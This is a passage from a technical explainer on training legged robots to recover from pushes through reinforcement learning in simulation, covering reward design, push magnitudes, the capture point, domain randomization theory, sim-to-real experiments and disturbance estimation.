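# Push-recovery training in legged robots: which robustness generalizes, and what it suggests about learned goals

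## How does a legged robot learn to recover from a push?

Push-recovery training teaches a legged robot to keep its balance by disturbing it while it learns to walk. Nearly all of the learning happens in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage, and engineers then copy the finished controller onto a real robot. Most of these robots are quadrupeds, four-legged machines often about the size of a dog, such as ANYmal from the Swiss company ANYbotics and the A1 and Go1 from the Chinese company Unitree. Two-legged robots can learn in much the same way, though they have a smaller base of support.

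A neural network called a policy turns the robot's sensor readings into joint commands. It learns any rules for catching a stumble through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good behaviour. A robot trained on simulated pushes may still fall under disturbances that the simulator never produced, and one that stays upright may no longer be doing its job. Both risks depend on what the training rewards and how it defines a push.

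### The training loop

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) set a pattern that much current work follows. The researchers simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal at once on a single graphics card. Each copy has to follow a commanded velocity and heading. Fifty times a second, the policy reads that copy's state: how fast the body moves and turns, which way gravity points, the angle and speed of each joint, the policy's own previous output, and the height of the ground at 108 nearby points. It then outputs a target angle for each of the three joints in every leg.

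A target angle is not yet a force. A much simpler device, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, converts it into a motor torque:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

Yang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids*, compare the PD controller to a spring and a damper. Kp is the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and Kd is the strength of a damper that resists motion. *Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion Control on Uneven Terrain* (2026), which trains a simulated A1, uses Kp = 100 and Kd = 2. A motionless joint 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from its target gets 10 newton-metres of torque. If the joint is already swinging towards the target at 2 radians per second, the damper subtracts 4 newton-metres, leaving 6. The PD controller in that paper runs 1,000 times a second and the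 policy only 100 times, so in the first milliseconds of a shove the controller resists using the existing targets, and the policy moves them afterwards. A few designs leave out the springs and have the policy output torques directly, as Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) do in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*.

After each step the simulator computes a reward, and the policy's task is to maximize the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Rudin and colleagues multiply a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay, so a reward 1.4 seconds away has half the weight of an immediate one. The discount rate matters for balance because the consequences of a bad step take a moment to arrive. Yang and colleagues, working with a simulated two-legged robot, took the relevant horizon to be between half a second and two seconds and set their discount rate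 to match.

The algorithm that adjusts the policy is usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used it to teach a small quadruped called Minitaur to trot and gallop, because it is stable and easy to run in parallel. During training, the simulator draws each action at random from a bell curve centred on the policy's output, so the robot keeps trying slightly different movements. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total future reward from the robot's present state. If an action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, PPO makes that action more probable in that state; if it leads to less, PPO makes it less probable. The algorithm also limits how far each batch of experience can move the policy. With the 20% limit that Rudin and colleagues use, an action that beat the prediction stops affecting the policy once the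 new policy is 1.2 times as likely to choose it as the old one was. The robots then collect fresh experience with the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

Each of the 4,096 robots takes 24 steps between updates, which gives 98,304 samples per update. *SleepWalking* (2026), a method for walking without a camera, still uses the same numbers. Rudin and colleagues ran 1,500 updates, which amounts to 12 minutes of simulated walking per robot, or about 34 days across all of them. The computer finished this in under 20 minutes.

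### What the reward contains

A typical reward increases when the robot moves as commanded and decreases when it moves badly. The table compares the main terms of the 2021 reward with those Wang, Yang and colleagues used to train a Go1 to walk under load (*Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). Each weight multiplies the quantity in its row, and some rows have different units in the two papers.

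| Quantity | Rudin and colleagues | Wang, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Match to commanded horizontal velocity (0 to 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Match to commanded turning rate (0 to 1) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Staying up | none | +0.5 |
| Tilt of the body, squared | none | −5 |
| Rate of roll and pitch, squared | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Vertical velocity, squared | −4 | −2 |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00002 | −0.00025 |
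| Change in the policy's output, squared | −0.25 | −0.02 |

The penalty on torque discourages waste and strain, and the penalty on changes in output discourages jerky motion. The two columns differ in how they penalize tilt. Rudin and colleagues penalize only the speed at which the body rolls or pitches, whereas Wang, Yang and colleagues penalize the tilt itself, measured as the sine of the angle. Their penalty is 0.15 at 10 degrees and 1.25 at 30 degrees, which is more than the reward for perfect velocity tracking.

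Both rewards score how closely the robot matches its commanded velocity as exp(−error²/0.25), with the error in metres per second. The robot keeps 78% of this reward at an error of 0.25 m/s, 37% at 0.5 m/s, and 2% at 1 m/s. Neither reward has a term for pushes or needs one, because a sudden shove of 1 m/s creates a tracking error of 1 m/s. The robot then loses almost all of its tracking reward and regains it as it returns to the commanded velocity.

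Falling reduces the robot's total reward more, because it ends the episode. When ANYmal's body touches the ground, the robot starts again elsewhere. Tan and colleagues ended episodes earlier, as soon as Minitaur tilted by more than 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. Neither reward in the table includes a separate penalty for falling. The robot instead loses the reward it can no longer collect, which at a discount of 0.99 is worth about a hundred steps of good walking. An episode can also end because its 20 seconds are up, and a policy should not learn to avoid that. Rudin and colleagues therefore add the critic's estimate of the missing future reward when time runs out, but not after a fall. Wang, Yang and colleagues also keep the total reward for each step from dropping below zero. Otherwise, a robot that was doing badly enough could improve its score by falling immediately.

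### How pushes enter the training

Rudin and colleagues pushed every simulated robot once every 10 seconds by changing the horizontal velocity of its body by a random amount, up to 1 m/s forwards or backwards and up to 1 m/s to either side. The largest possible push, along a diagonal, was 1.4 m/s. At that rate, a full training run delivers nearly 300,000 pushes. They said the pushes were meant to teach the robots a more stable stance before the move to real hardware. They also randomized ground friction and added noise to the sensor readings, both part of the broader practice of domain randomization.

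Before 2021, Tan and colleagues had already applied perturbation forces to the simulated Minitaur for the same reason. Rudin and colleagues supplied a convenient version of the idea in code that they gave away. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train with that code and push their robots every 15 seconds by up to 1 m/s. *MorFiC* (2026), a method for controlling quadrupeds of different builds with one policy, uses the same interval and maximum. Others push more gently but more often, or add some rotation. In *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026), whose robot climbs and jumps over obstacles, Wang, Pashangpour and colleagues push every 4 to 6 seconds by up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction, and also set the body spinning slightly. The round figure of 1 m/s may well survive partly because it came with the software.

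This kind of push is also a simplification. The simulated robot's whole body changes velocity instantly without anything touching it, whereas a real shove lands on a particular spot, takes time, and may turn the body as well as move it.

### How hard is a push?

Some papers describe pushes as changes of velocity and others as forces in newtons. Converting between them requires the duration of the force and the mass of the robot:

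change of velocity = force × duration / mass

A push's impulse is its force multiplied by its duration, measured in newton-seconds (N·s). Changing a 50 kg robot's velocity by 1 m/s takes an impulse of 50 N·s. A 100 N push lasting 0.2 seconds has an impulse of 20 N·s and changes the same robot's velocity by 0.4 m/s. The same push changes a 12.5 kg robot's velocity by 1.6 m/s, a larger change than any in the standard recipe.

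A push's force in newtons therefore means little without its duration. *Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion Control on Uneven Terrain* computes the force needed to change the robot's velocity by 0.5 m/s within 10 milliseconds, because its simulator has to apply pushes as forces. For an A1 of 12.454 kg, that force is about 620 N, roughly five times the robot's weight. The same change in velocity over 0.2 seconds would need only 31 N.

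The conversion assumes that nothing else acts on the robot during the push. This is nearly true for a push of 10 milliseconds, but less so for one of 0.2 seconds, because the feet push back against the ground in that time. For a lasting force, the assumption fails. Wang, Yang and colleagues also apply steady forces of up to 70 N for 11 seconds at a time. The robot can lean into such a force and keep walking, even though the formula gives an impulse of 770 N·s, which would be enough to throw any small quadruped into the air. Steady pulls and sharp kicks are different problems for a controller, so a controller that handles one well may not handle the other.

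Whether a robot can absorb a kick depends on where it can put its feet. In 2006 Pratt, Carff and colleagues, in *Capture Point*, worked this out for two-legged robots. The capture point is the place on the ground where the robot must step in order to come to a complete stop. To find it, they treat the robot as a single mass on a weightless leg, moving at a constant height h. A mass like this accelerates away from its foot, faster the further it has already gone. If the foot lands too close, the mass passes over it and carries on; if it lands too far ahead, the mass stops short and falls back. Between the two lies one distance at which the mass comes to rest exactly above the foot:

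distance = v × √(h/g)

Here v is the horizontal velocity and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². If a push sets a robot moving at 1 m/s and its centre of mass is 0.5 m high, the distance is 0.23 m. If the feet on the ground enclose that point, the robot can stop without stepping. Otherwise, it must step there, or take at least two steps if its leg cannot reach that far.

In the same model, the foot slips unless the ratio of step distance to height stays below the ground's friction coefficient. For the 1 m/s kick that ratio is 0.45, just under the lowest friction coefficient (0.5) that Rudin and colleagues use in training. For a diagonal kick of 1.4 m/s it is 0.64, so on their most slippery floor no policy could stop a robot of this height in a single step. These figures are only a rough guide for a quadruped, which can spread the force over more feet and rotate its body.

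Yang and colleagues used the capture point to decide how hard to push a simulated Valkyrie, NASA's two-legged humanoid. The robot weighs 137 kg, and its centre of mass is 1.1 m high, with 13 cm of foot in front of it. From these dimensions, the capture point formula gives 0.39 m/s as the greatest forward velocity the robot can absorb without stepping, which corresponds to an impulse of 53 N·s. They trained the policy with pushes between half and twice that impulse, so the robot could absorb some in place but had to step to recover from others. The paper that introduced the quadruped recipe gives no comparable derivation for its round figure of 1 m/s.

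### When conditions leave the training range

A quantity's training range is the interval from which its values are drawn during training, such as 0 to 1 m/s for a push. Conditions in real use are not limited to that range. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in training and those in use, such as a steeper slope, a harder shove or a heavier load. A policy can go wrong under such a shift in two ways, which require different tests.

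In a capability failure, the robot becomes incompetent. Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal on slopes of up to 25 degrees, and in simulation it could not climb anything steeper, though it could slide down with moderate success. Part of this failure may be physical, because feet slip on a steep enough slope under any controller. A clearer example occurs when training episodes end at a fall, because the policy never practises what to do once the body is on the ground. Wang, Pashangpour and colleagues warn that a fallen robot may then move unpredictably. They let each episode continue until the body had touched the ground for a tenth of a second, which was long enough for the policy to learn some safe behaviour there. With longer delays, the policy became too cautious to attempt difficult terrain.

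In goal misgeneralization, a robot stays competent but pursues something other than the intended goal. For example, a quadruped with a camera might train on marked paths, some straight and some curved, with commands that always point along the path. Following the command and following the path earn the same reward there, so the robot could learn either. Following the path is a proxy goal, one that produces nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. If an operator then commands a robot that learned this proxy to leave the path and cross an open floor, it keeps walking smoothly along the path. It can turn, since it turns whenever the path does. It also recovers from every shove, so a test that counts falls would not reveal the failure.

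Real cases may be harder to classify. The A1 in *Neuromorphic Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion Control on Uneven Terrain* trains with its sideways and turning commands fixed at zero. If someone commanded it to turn and it walked steadily straight ahead, it might never have learned to turn, or it might be able to turn but have learned to ignore that part of the command. To find out, an experimenter would first have to get the robot to turn some other way.

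## What does randomizing the simulator achieve?

Engineers can't know exactly which floors, loads and motor delays a walking robot will meet, so most train it on a wide range of them. In domain randomization, the simulator randomly varies the physics, terrain, sensor noise and pushes. Dynamics randomization is the part that varies the robot's own physics, such as its mass, motor gain and motor delay.

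A survey, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), lists randomizing the simulator among the most common remedies for the mismatch between simulators and real machines. In *Remember Where You Walk*, Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree Go2 quadruped to explore mazes while varying its trunk mass, foot size, joint damping, motor strength and delay, as well as gravity, ground friction and the softness of contacts. They also pushed it by up to 0.3 m/s. Yet some quadrupeds have walked well without any dynamics randomization, and others have fallen despite it. What the training maximizes helps explain both outcomes.

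### An average over simulated worlds

At the start of an episode, the simulator draws a set of parameters ξ (friction, mass, delay and so on) from a fixed probability distribution p. The policy π then collects some total reward R(π, ξ) in that world. Training searches for the policy with the highest average:

J(π) = E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

The E stands for expected value, which is the sum of each world's reward multiplied by that world's probability. For most quantities, p is uniform over the training range. For instance, *MorFiC* draws the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.25, with every value equally likely.

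An invented example shows how averaging over simulated floors can determine which gait is best. Suppose a robot can walk in only two ways. An upright gait scores 100 on a grippy floor and 0 on a slippery one, where the robot falls. A crouched gait is slower but safe, and scores 80 on both. The upright gait averages 95 if 5% of the simulated floors are slippery, but only 70 if 30% are. The crouched gait therefore has the higher average once more than 20% of the floors are slippery.

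The engineer's choice of training range determines which gait is best, since the robot, the reward and real floors are the same in all these cases. If a floor counts as slippery when its friction coefficient is below 0.3, a uniform range from 0.25 to 1.25 contains 5% slippery floors, and a range from 0 to 1 contains 30%. Lowering the range by 0.25 therefore replaces one gait with the other. A range from 0.5 to 1.25 would contain no slippery floors, and the robot would learn to walk upright without ever having slipped.

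The 5% case is more troubling because the best policy falls on every slippery floor, even though slippery floors are in the training range. More training would not help, because this policy already has the highest possible average. So a robot can't necessarily cope with a condition just because it was in the training range. Training on too many slippery floors also hurts performance. If only 1% of the floors in a real warehouse are slippery, a robot that learned to crouch averages 80 there when it could have averaged 99.

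An engineer who cannot accept falls might maximize the reward in the worst world instead of the average. The crouched gait then wins by 80 to 0, however rare slippery floors are. He and Xu (2026) surveyed 232 works in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* and judge this caution useful when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences. Otherwise, they think it wastes performance. They also find that engineers still choose randomization ranges largely by trial and error.

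### When does a good average carry over to the real world?

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which the average-best policy must do well on the real machine. They define the sim-to-real gap as the best possible policy's reward in the real world minus the trained policy's reward there. In the simplest version of their model, the simulator can produce M equally likely worlds, and one of them is the real one, but nobody knows which.

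The central step of the proof assumes that some policy loses at most C in each of the M worlds, compared with the best possible in that world. The average-best policy must then lose at most C on average, or it would not have the best average. Because no loss can be negative, its loss in any single world is at most M × C, and this includes the real world if it is one of the M.

In the two-gait example, the crouched gait loses 20 on grippy floors and nothing on slippery ones, so C is 20. If the two floors are equally likely, the gait with the best average can lose at most 2 × 20 = 40 on either. That excludes the upright gait, which loses 80 on a slippery floor. When the worlds are not equally likely, the bound becomes C divided by the probability of the real world. If slippery floors have a probability of 5%, the bound for them is 20/0.05 = 400, which guarantees nothing because it is far more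 than the robot can lose. At that probability, the upright gait has the better average.

Chen and colleagues construct a policy with a small C. It uses its early experience to identify which world it is in and then acts accordingly, so it needs a memory. They prove that the gap grows only about as fast as the square root of the episode's length, so an episode four times as long can have roughly twice the total gap, or half the gap per step. If the worlds are easy enough to tell apart, the gap grows even more slowly. The result does not cover the standard quadruped policy of Rudin and colleagues, which receives only the current readings and its own last output.

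Legged robots also don't fit the other assumptions well. Chen and colleagues require that the robot can get from any state to any other within a bounded time. Without this condition, they prove, the average-best policy can lose reward in proportion to the length of the episode, which is the worst rate possible for any policy. They point out that a mechanical arm meets the condition because it can always move back. A quadruped that falls over and cannot stand up violates it. The proofs also assume a finite set of actions, whereas joint targets vary continuously. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of balancing a pole on a cart, notes that every known bound of this type has a similar restriction.

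The theory is most informative about how wide the ranges should be. Friction and mass can take infinitely many values, so the chance of drawing the real world exactly is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore ask how likely the simulator is to draw a world close to the real one, and their bound on the gap is inversely proportional to that probability. Suppose an engineer randomizes ten quantities independently and doubles the width of every range. If the old ranges already contained the real values, the chance of landing near all ten at once falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the bound grows by the same factor. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound, but a wider range is only worth having if it includes real conditions that the narrower one missed.

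*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) examines what an engineer gains by fitting the distribution of simulator parameters to recordings from the real system before training, so that less of the training happens in simulated worlds unlike the real one.

### A quadruped that walked without dynamics randomization

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known experimental challenge to randomizing the simulator. Another team had found that policies for the Laikago, an early Unitree quadruped, failed when copied directly from simulation, and then adapted them further on the robot itself. Xie and colleagues trained policies for the same robot and similar gaits without dynamics randomization, pushes or slopes, and the real robot was able to walk with them.

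Unlike the standard recipe, they rewarded the policy for imitating a crude reference gait, in which the feet lift in a fixed rhythm and the body moves at constant speed. The gaits they tested most were the trot, in which diagonally opposite legs swing together, and the pace, in which both legs on one side swing together. The policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and the joint springs were soft, with a stiffness Kp of 40.

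The team tested the limits of each policy by increasing one disturbance at a time until the robot could no longer stay balanced for 10 seconds. They note that a robot could pass this test while failing to follow the commanded speed. They tested three separately trained policies per gait in simulation, but only one per gait on the real robot because they feared damaging the hardware.

| Limit of what the robot survived | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
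|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most added mass (kg) | 9 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Longest delay (ms) | 17 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Lowest joint stiffness (trained at 40) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| Steepest upward slope (degrees) | 11 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Steepest downward slope (degrees) | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Strongest sideways force for 5 seconds (N) | 50 | not measured | 43 | not measured |

These margins are much larger than the simulator's probable errors. The Laikago's real delay was under 4 milliseconds, and the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value. So even without randomization, the policies were more robust than they needed to be for walking on level ground.

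The same table shows that simulation can overstate a robot's limits. Delay tolerance carried over almost exactly, but the pacing robot carried only 8 kg, against 20 kg in simulation, and neither gait could climb slopes steeper than 4 degrees, against 11 and 13 in simulation. The team couldn't make the same comparison for pushes because they had no equipment for applying a measured force. They pushed the robot by hand and reported that it recovered.

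Xie and colleagues then investigated why the earlier project had failed. To make their own design more like the earlier one, they removed the estimate of body velocity from the pacing policy and raised the joint stiffness to 160 in the trotting policy. They trained each altered design with and without dynamics randomization, which varied the robot's mass by 20%, its inertia by 50%, its joint stiffness by 20 units either way and its delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds. The limits below are from simulation, with the spread across three trained policies. The last column gives the outcome on the real robot.

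| Policy | Added mass (kg) | Delay (ms) | Sideways force (N) | Upward slope (degrees) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 ± 3 | 17 ± 1 | 43 ± 2 | 13 ± 1 | success |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | 18 ± 0 | 12 ± 2 | 22 ± 0 | 4 ± 0 | failure |
| Pace, no velocity estimate, randomized | 9 ± 4 | 38 ± 2 | 13 ± 5 | 4 ± 1 | failure |
| Trot, original design | 9 ± 3 | 17 ± 1 | 50 ± 7 | 11 ± 1 | success |
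| Trot, stiff joints | 18 ± 12 | 17 ± 4 | 18 ± 6 | 10 ± 0 | failure |
| Trot, stiff joints, randomized | 8 ± 1 | 41 ± 1 | 12 ± 8 | 12 ± 1 | failure |

Randomization more than doubled the delay that both altered designs could tolerate, but it helped them little otherwise and did not make them better at withstanding pushes. The pacing policy's limit for added mass fell by half, even though mass was among the randomized quantities. The sideways force it could withstand also fell, from 22 N to 13 N. The stiff trot shows a similar drop, but the spread between its three policies is too large to conclude anything.

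Training with pushes did not fix the design either. Without a velocity estimate, the real robot often fell sideways while pacing, so the team trained more pacing policies with sideways pushes. With these policies, the robot fell in much the same way. The capture point formula suggests that a policy cannot tell how far to step if it cannot tell a slow sideways drift from a fast one, and more practice does not supply that missing measurement. A policy with a memory might have worked out the velocity from earlier readings, but these policies had none.

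With stiff joints, the real robot failed differently. It occasionally kicked a foot backwards because the foot had not yet landed when the policy moved on to the part of the stride where it should be on the ground. At four times the stiffness, a joint the same distance from its target produces four times the torque, so a small timing error causes a violent movement. With soft joints, the legs lag far behind their targets, and the policy in effect sets forces instead of positions.

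Randomization also slowed the robot when the design was sound. When Xie and colleagues retrained the original trotting design with dynamics randomization, its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot. This is a milder form of the caution seen in the example's crouched gait. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) similarly reports that a wide randomization range tends to make a biped's policy conservative.

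Only randomizing the delay had a clear benefit. A policy trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds, and no other randomization, stayed upright with a delay of 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the robot, compared with 17 for policies trained without delays. The Laikago didn't need this, because its real delay was under 4 milliseconds, but a robot with slower electronics would. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend using simulation to find which parameters a policy is sensitive to, and randomizing only those in which the simulator may be badly wrong.

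Their evidence refutes the idea that every quadruped needs dynamics randomization. But they tested only one robot with gentle gaits, and they expected the mismatch between the simulator and reality to be worse for running and jumping.

### Where leaving it out goes wrong

An experiment with a faster robot had the opposite result. *Robust High-speed Running for Quadruped Robots via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellegarda and Nguyen, 2021) rewarded a simulated 12 kg quadruped, based on the Unitree A1, for running forwards as fast as it could. The paper trained policies in one physics simulator, PyBullet, and tested them in another, Gazebo, as a stand-in for the real world. Each policy had ten attempts to run for 20 seconds.

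Without randomization, the robot fell within 2 metres. With only the friction varied, it covered 5 metres. With the mass of each body part also varied by up to 10% and a load of up to 15 kg usually attached, it covered 14. It failed every run under every lesser combination, but with the mass variation raised to 20%, it completed all ten runs and covered about 79 metres in each, or nearly 4 m/s.

The randomization seems to have helped by keeping the policy from depending on the peculiarities of one simulator. It can hardly have helped by preparing the policy for a heavier body, since the robot in these tests carried no load and had its normal mass. Bellegarda and Nguyen suspected that the policy was exploiting the simulator, because even with randomization it reached unrealistic speeds unless they capped the reward for speed at 6 m/s. Such exploitation may explain why their result differs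 from that of Xie and colleagues, whose policies had to imitate a sensible gait at around 1 m/s. A policy free to use any motion that gains speed may well find one that works only because of an error in the simulated contacts.

Nobody ran these policies on a real robot, and ten runs of one policy do not show how much a second training run would have differed. That difference matters when changing one range from 10% to 20% turns total failure into total success. The results are also consistent with Xie and colleagues' view that the rest of the design is important. The successful policy chose foot positions, while policies that chose joint angles with the same randomization succeeded in zero to nine of their ten runs, depending on the stiffness and damping of the joints.

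*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) provides similar hardware evidence from a wheeled robot. One policy was trained without any randomization or sensor noise. In an equally unrandomized simulation, it survived about as often as the others, but on the real bicycle, policies trained this way caused strong vibrations and instant falls. Because the experiment removed sensor noise along with everything else, it does not show which part of the randomization mattered.

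In *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies*, Rytz, Ly and Havoutis (2025) compared several ways to randomize joint stiffness and damping while training a single policy for quadrupeds from 12 to 50 kg, and tested the results on a real ANYmal. The robot walked safely, even with a 13 kg load, when they drew the values from a wide range throughout training or from a narrow range that widened as the policy improved. With two other methods, which tied the values more closely to each robot's mass, it could stand but not keep walking. When they let the ranges in those methods adapt too, it walked, but unsteadily or less accurately.

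The comparison is not entirely fair, since the policies that failed to walk ran with two to ten times as much joint damping on the real robot as the successful ones. A policy for many robots also has an obvious need for variation that a policy for one Laikago lacks. Rytz and colleagues add a case in which the randomized quantity does differ between targets, and there the wide range helped on hardware.

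### Measuring the robot instead

An engineer can also correct the simulator's model of the robot, usually starting with the motors. According to He and Xu, Tan and colleagues could not transfer Minitaur's policy from simulation to the real robot with dynamics randomization alone. They had to improve the simulated motors first and then randomize what was still uncertain.

Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly and are fairly easy to describe with equations. ANYmal's have gears and a spring between motor and joint, so the torque at the joint depends on what the motor was doing a moment earlier. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, replaced the equations with a small neural network. It takes the joint's speed and its distance from the target, now and at 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier, and predicts the torque the real motor would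 produce. To collect training data, they had the robot move its feet up and down at many speeds for less than four minutes while they disturbed it by hand. Recording 12 joints 400 times a second gave them more than a million samples.

On the motions of a trained walking policy, the network's torque predictions were off by an average of about 1 newton-metre. A model of an ideal motor, which delivers any commanded torque at once, was off by 5.7. The team trained one policy with the ideal motor model and another with a detailed set of equations they had tuned for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling. The policy trained with the network walked for five minutes without a failure, and in a separate trial it followed joystick commands while people pushed the robot. With the same method, ANYmal also learned to stand up from all nine fallen positions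 the team placed it in.

Hwangbo and colleagues still used randomization, training on 30 versions of ANYmal with masses varied by up to 15% and centres of mass by up to 2 cm. Policies trained in otherwise the same way but with a bad model of the motors fell at the first step, so varying the masses did not make up for the bad model. They did not try the good model without the varied masses, so it is unknown whether that would have been enough. Other teams have continued to combine randomization with a good motor model. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a quadruped trained with random pushes, varied friction and mass, and a learned motor model, and reports significant trouble on the real robot before the motor model was added.

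Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, dropped dynamics randomization and instead fitted the simulator's physical parameters to the real robot. Their method needs about 20 seconds of data and no torque sensors. They hang the robot in the air, swing all its legs back and forth at a steadily rising frequency, and record the joint angles. Then 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different guesses for the parameters, repeat the same commands. Each copy's error is the average squared difference between its joint angles and the real ones. A search algorithm keeps the better guesses, varies them and tries again, for 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card. For a robot with 12 joints, it fits 49 numbers: the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each joint, and one delay for the whole robot.

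Some of the fitted values were far from what the engineers would have assumed. In one hip joint of Tytan, a 52 kg quadruped built at ETH Zurich, the fitted inertia was about four times what the motor's parts would suggest, partly because the design drawings underestimated the weight of the leg. Randomizing the inertia by 50% around the expected value would not have covered the fitted value. The theory of Chen and colleagues excludes this situation by assuming that the real world is one of the simulated ones.

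On ANYmal, Bjelonic and colleagues compared three policies, all trained without dynamics randomization. The policy trained using only the robot's dimensions and masses lost its balance when commanded to walk forwards, and a crane had to catch the robot. The policy with a learned motor network and the one with the 49 fitted numbers both walked, at about 0.85 m/s when commanded to walk at 1 m/s. Of these three policies, then, only the two that relied on measurement kept the robot walking. The comparison did not include a policy trained on the uncorrected robot with generous dynamics randomization, so it cannot show whether measurement or randomization works better. Bjelonic and colleagues argue that such a policy would have needed very heavy randomization, and more of it the faster the robot steps.

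They also report that ANYmal used 32% less energy per metre, and they attribute part of the saving to straighter knees, which they say accurate measurement makes possible. That would be a case of the upright gait outperforming the crouched one. But it is unclear how much of the saving came from the absence of randomization, because the figure compares a newer model of ANYmal with an older one and the new policy's reward penalized energy loss differently.

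Measurement can only correct what the simulator already represents. In the fitted simulator, ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s, but on the ground it reached only about 3 m/s because the battery, which the simulator did not model, could not supply enough current. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, argue that randomization has the same limit. They show that varying a simulator's parameters is mathematically equivalent to adding an extra torque at each joint, and that the simulator's equations restrict which extra torques are possible. If the equations leave out how a gearbox sticks and slips, no choice of mass or friction will reproduce it.

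One remedy is to randomize the torques themselves. At the start of each episode, a small neural network gets random weights and adds torques that depend on what the robot is doing. The network is never fitted to real data. The policy has to walk under thousands of these random networks, and in tests on a 100 kg humanoid it withstood unfamiliar conditions better than policies trained with ordinary randomization.

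With ordinary randomization, engineers still have to judge how wide the ranges should be. Cha and colleagues write that a range should balance generalization with performance, but there is no theoretical way to determine that balance in advance. Some teams find it by watching the real robot. *HuMBLE* (2026), also on humanoids, randomized joint friction on one robot because its ankle mechanism tended to stick, and added rough ground to another's training after its ankles proved too stiff in the first trials.

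Measurement can replace only part of the randomization for a robot that has to recover from pushes. An engineer can measure the robot's mass, delay and joint friction in a laboratory, but floor friction and the strength of a shove depend on where the robot is used. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore kept randomizing pushes, ground friction and terrain after they had stopped randomizing everything else. Somebody still has to choose the ranges for those quantities, and that choice determines which falls the robot is trained to avoid.

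## Which kinds of robustness carry over to real robots and untrained conditions?

A robustness test can differ from training in the disturbance applied and in whether the robot is real or simulated. The disturbance may be within the training range, of a trained kind but larger, or of a kind the simulator never produced. Success in one respect does not imply success in the other, so a policy that survives a push twice as large as those in training in simulation may still fall under an ordinary push on a real robot.

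Many of the best results outside the training range come from robots that estimate what is disturbing them as they walk. Some learn to infer hidden conditions from their recent history, and others calculate the disturbance using the laws of mechanics.

### Inferring hidden conditions from recent history

A real robot has no sensor for floor friction or the weight of its load, but a simulator has exact values for both. In teacher-student training, a teacher policy first learns with this information, and a student policy then learns to act without it.

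In *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained the ANYmal robot by having a student network copy a teacher. The teacher received the shape of the ground around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any outside push. The student received only what the real robot can sense, along with a record of the last two seconds. It learned to copy both the teacher's actions and the teacher's internal summary of the hidden information. The student controlled the simulated robot during this stage while the teacher supplied the targets to copy at every step, so the student also learned what to do after its own mistakes. A similar network trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher could not walk on a slope or cross a step.

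The memory also helped against steady pushes. When Lee and colleagues applied a sideways force of 50 N to the simulated robot for five seconds, the student with two seconds of memory strayed 35.5% less from its course than one with 20 milliseconds. A separate network could reconstruct the terrain and the foot contacts from the student's internal state, which suggests that the student infers them.

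Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, adapted the idea to the cheaper A1. They compressed 17 numbers describing the surroundings and the robot, such as friction, load and motor strength, into eight, and trained a policy that took those eight as input. A second network then learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movement, mainly by comparing the movement the policy commanded with the one that followed. The network need not identify the friction or the load correctly, because conditions that require the same response can share the same eight numbers. On the robot, the estimate updates only ten times a second while the policy acts a hundred times a second, so in the first moments of a shove the policy has to rely on its direct readings.

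### Calculating the disturbance

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, added a disturbance observer, a standard tool of control engineering, to a learned policy for the Lite3, an 11.6 kg quadruped from the Chinese company DeepRobotics. For a single joint, the observer starts from Newton's second law:

inertia × acceleration = motor torque + known torques + disturbance

The known torques come from gravity, the leg's own motion and the force of the ground on the foot. Everything else counts as disturbance, including a load, a weak motor, a shove or an error in the model. Solving this equation for the disturbance at every instant requires the joint's acceleration. The robot measures joint speed, not acceleration, and computing acceleration from successive speed readings amplifies their noise. When Han and colleagues tried a policy that used disturbances computed this way, the real robot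 quickly fell.

The observer instead keeps a running estimate and corrects it in proportion to the remaining error:

rate of change of estimate = L × (disturbance − estimate)

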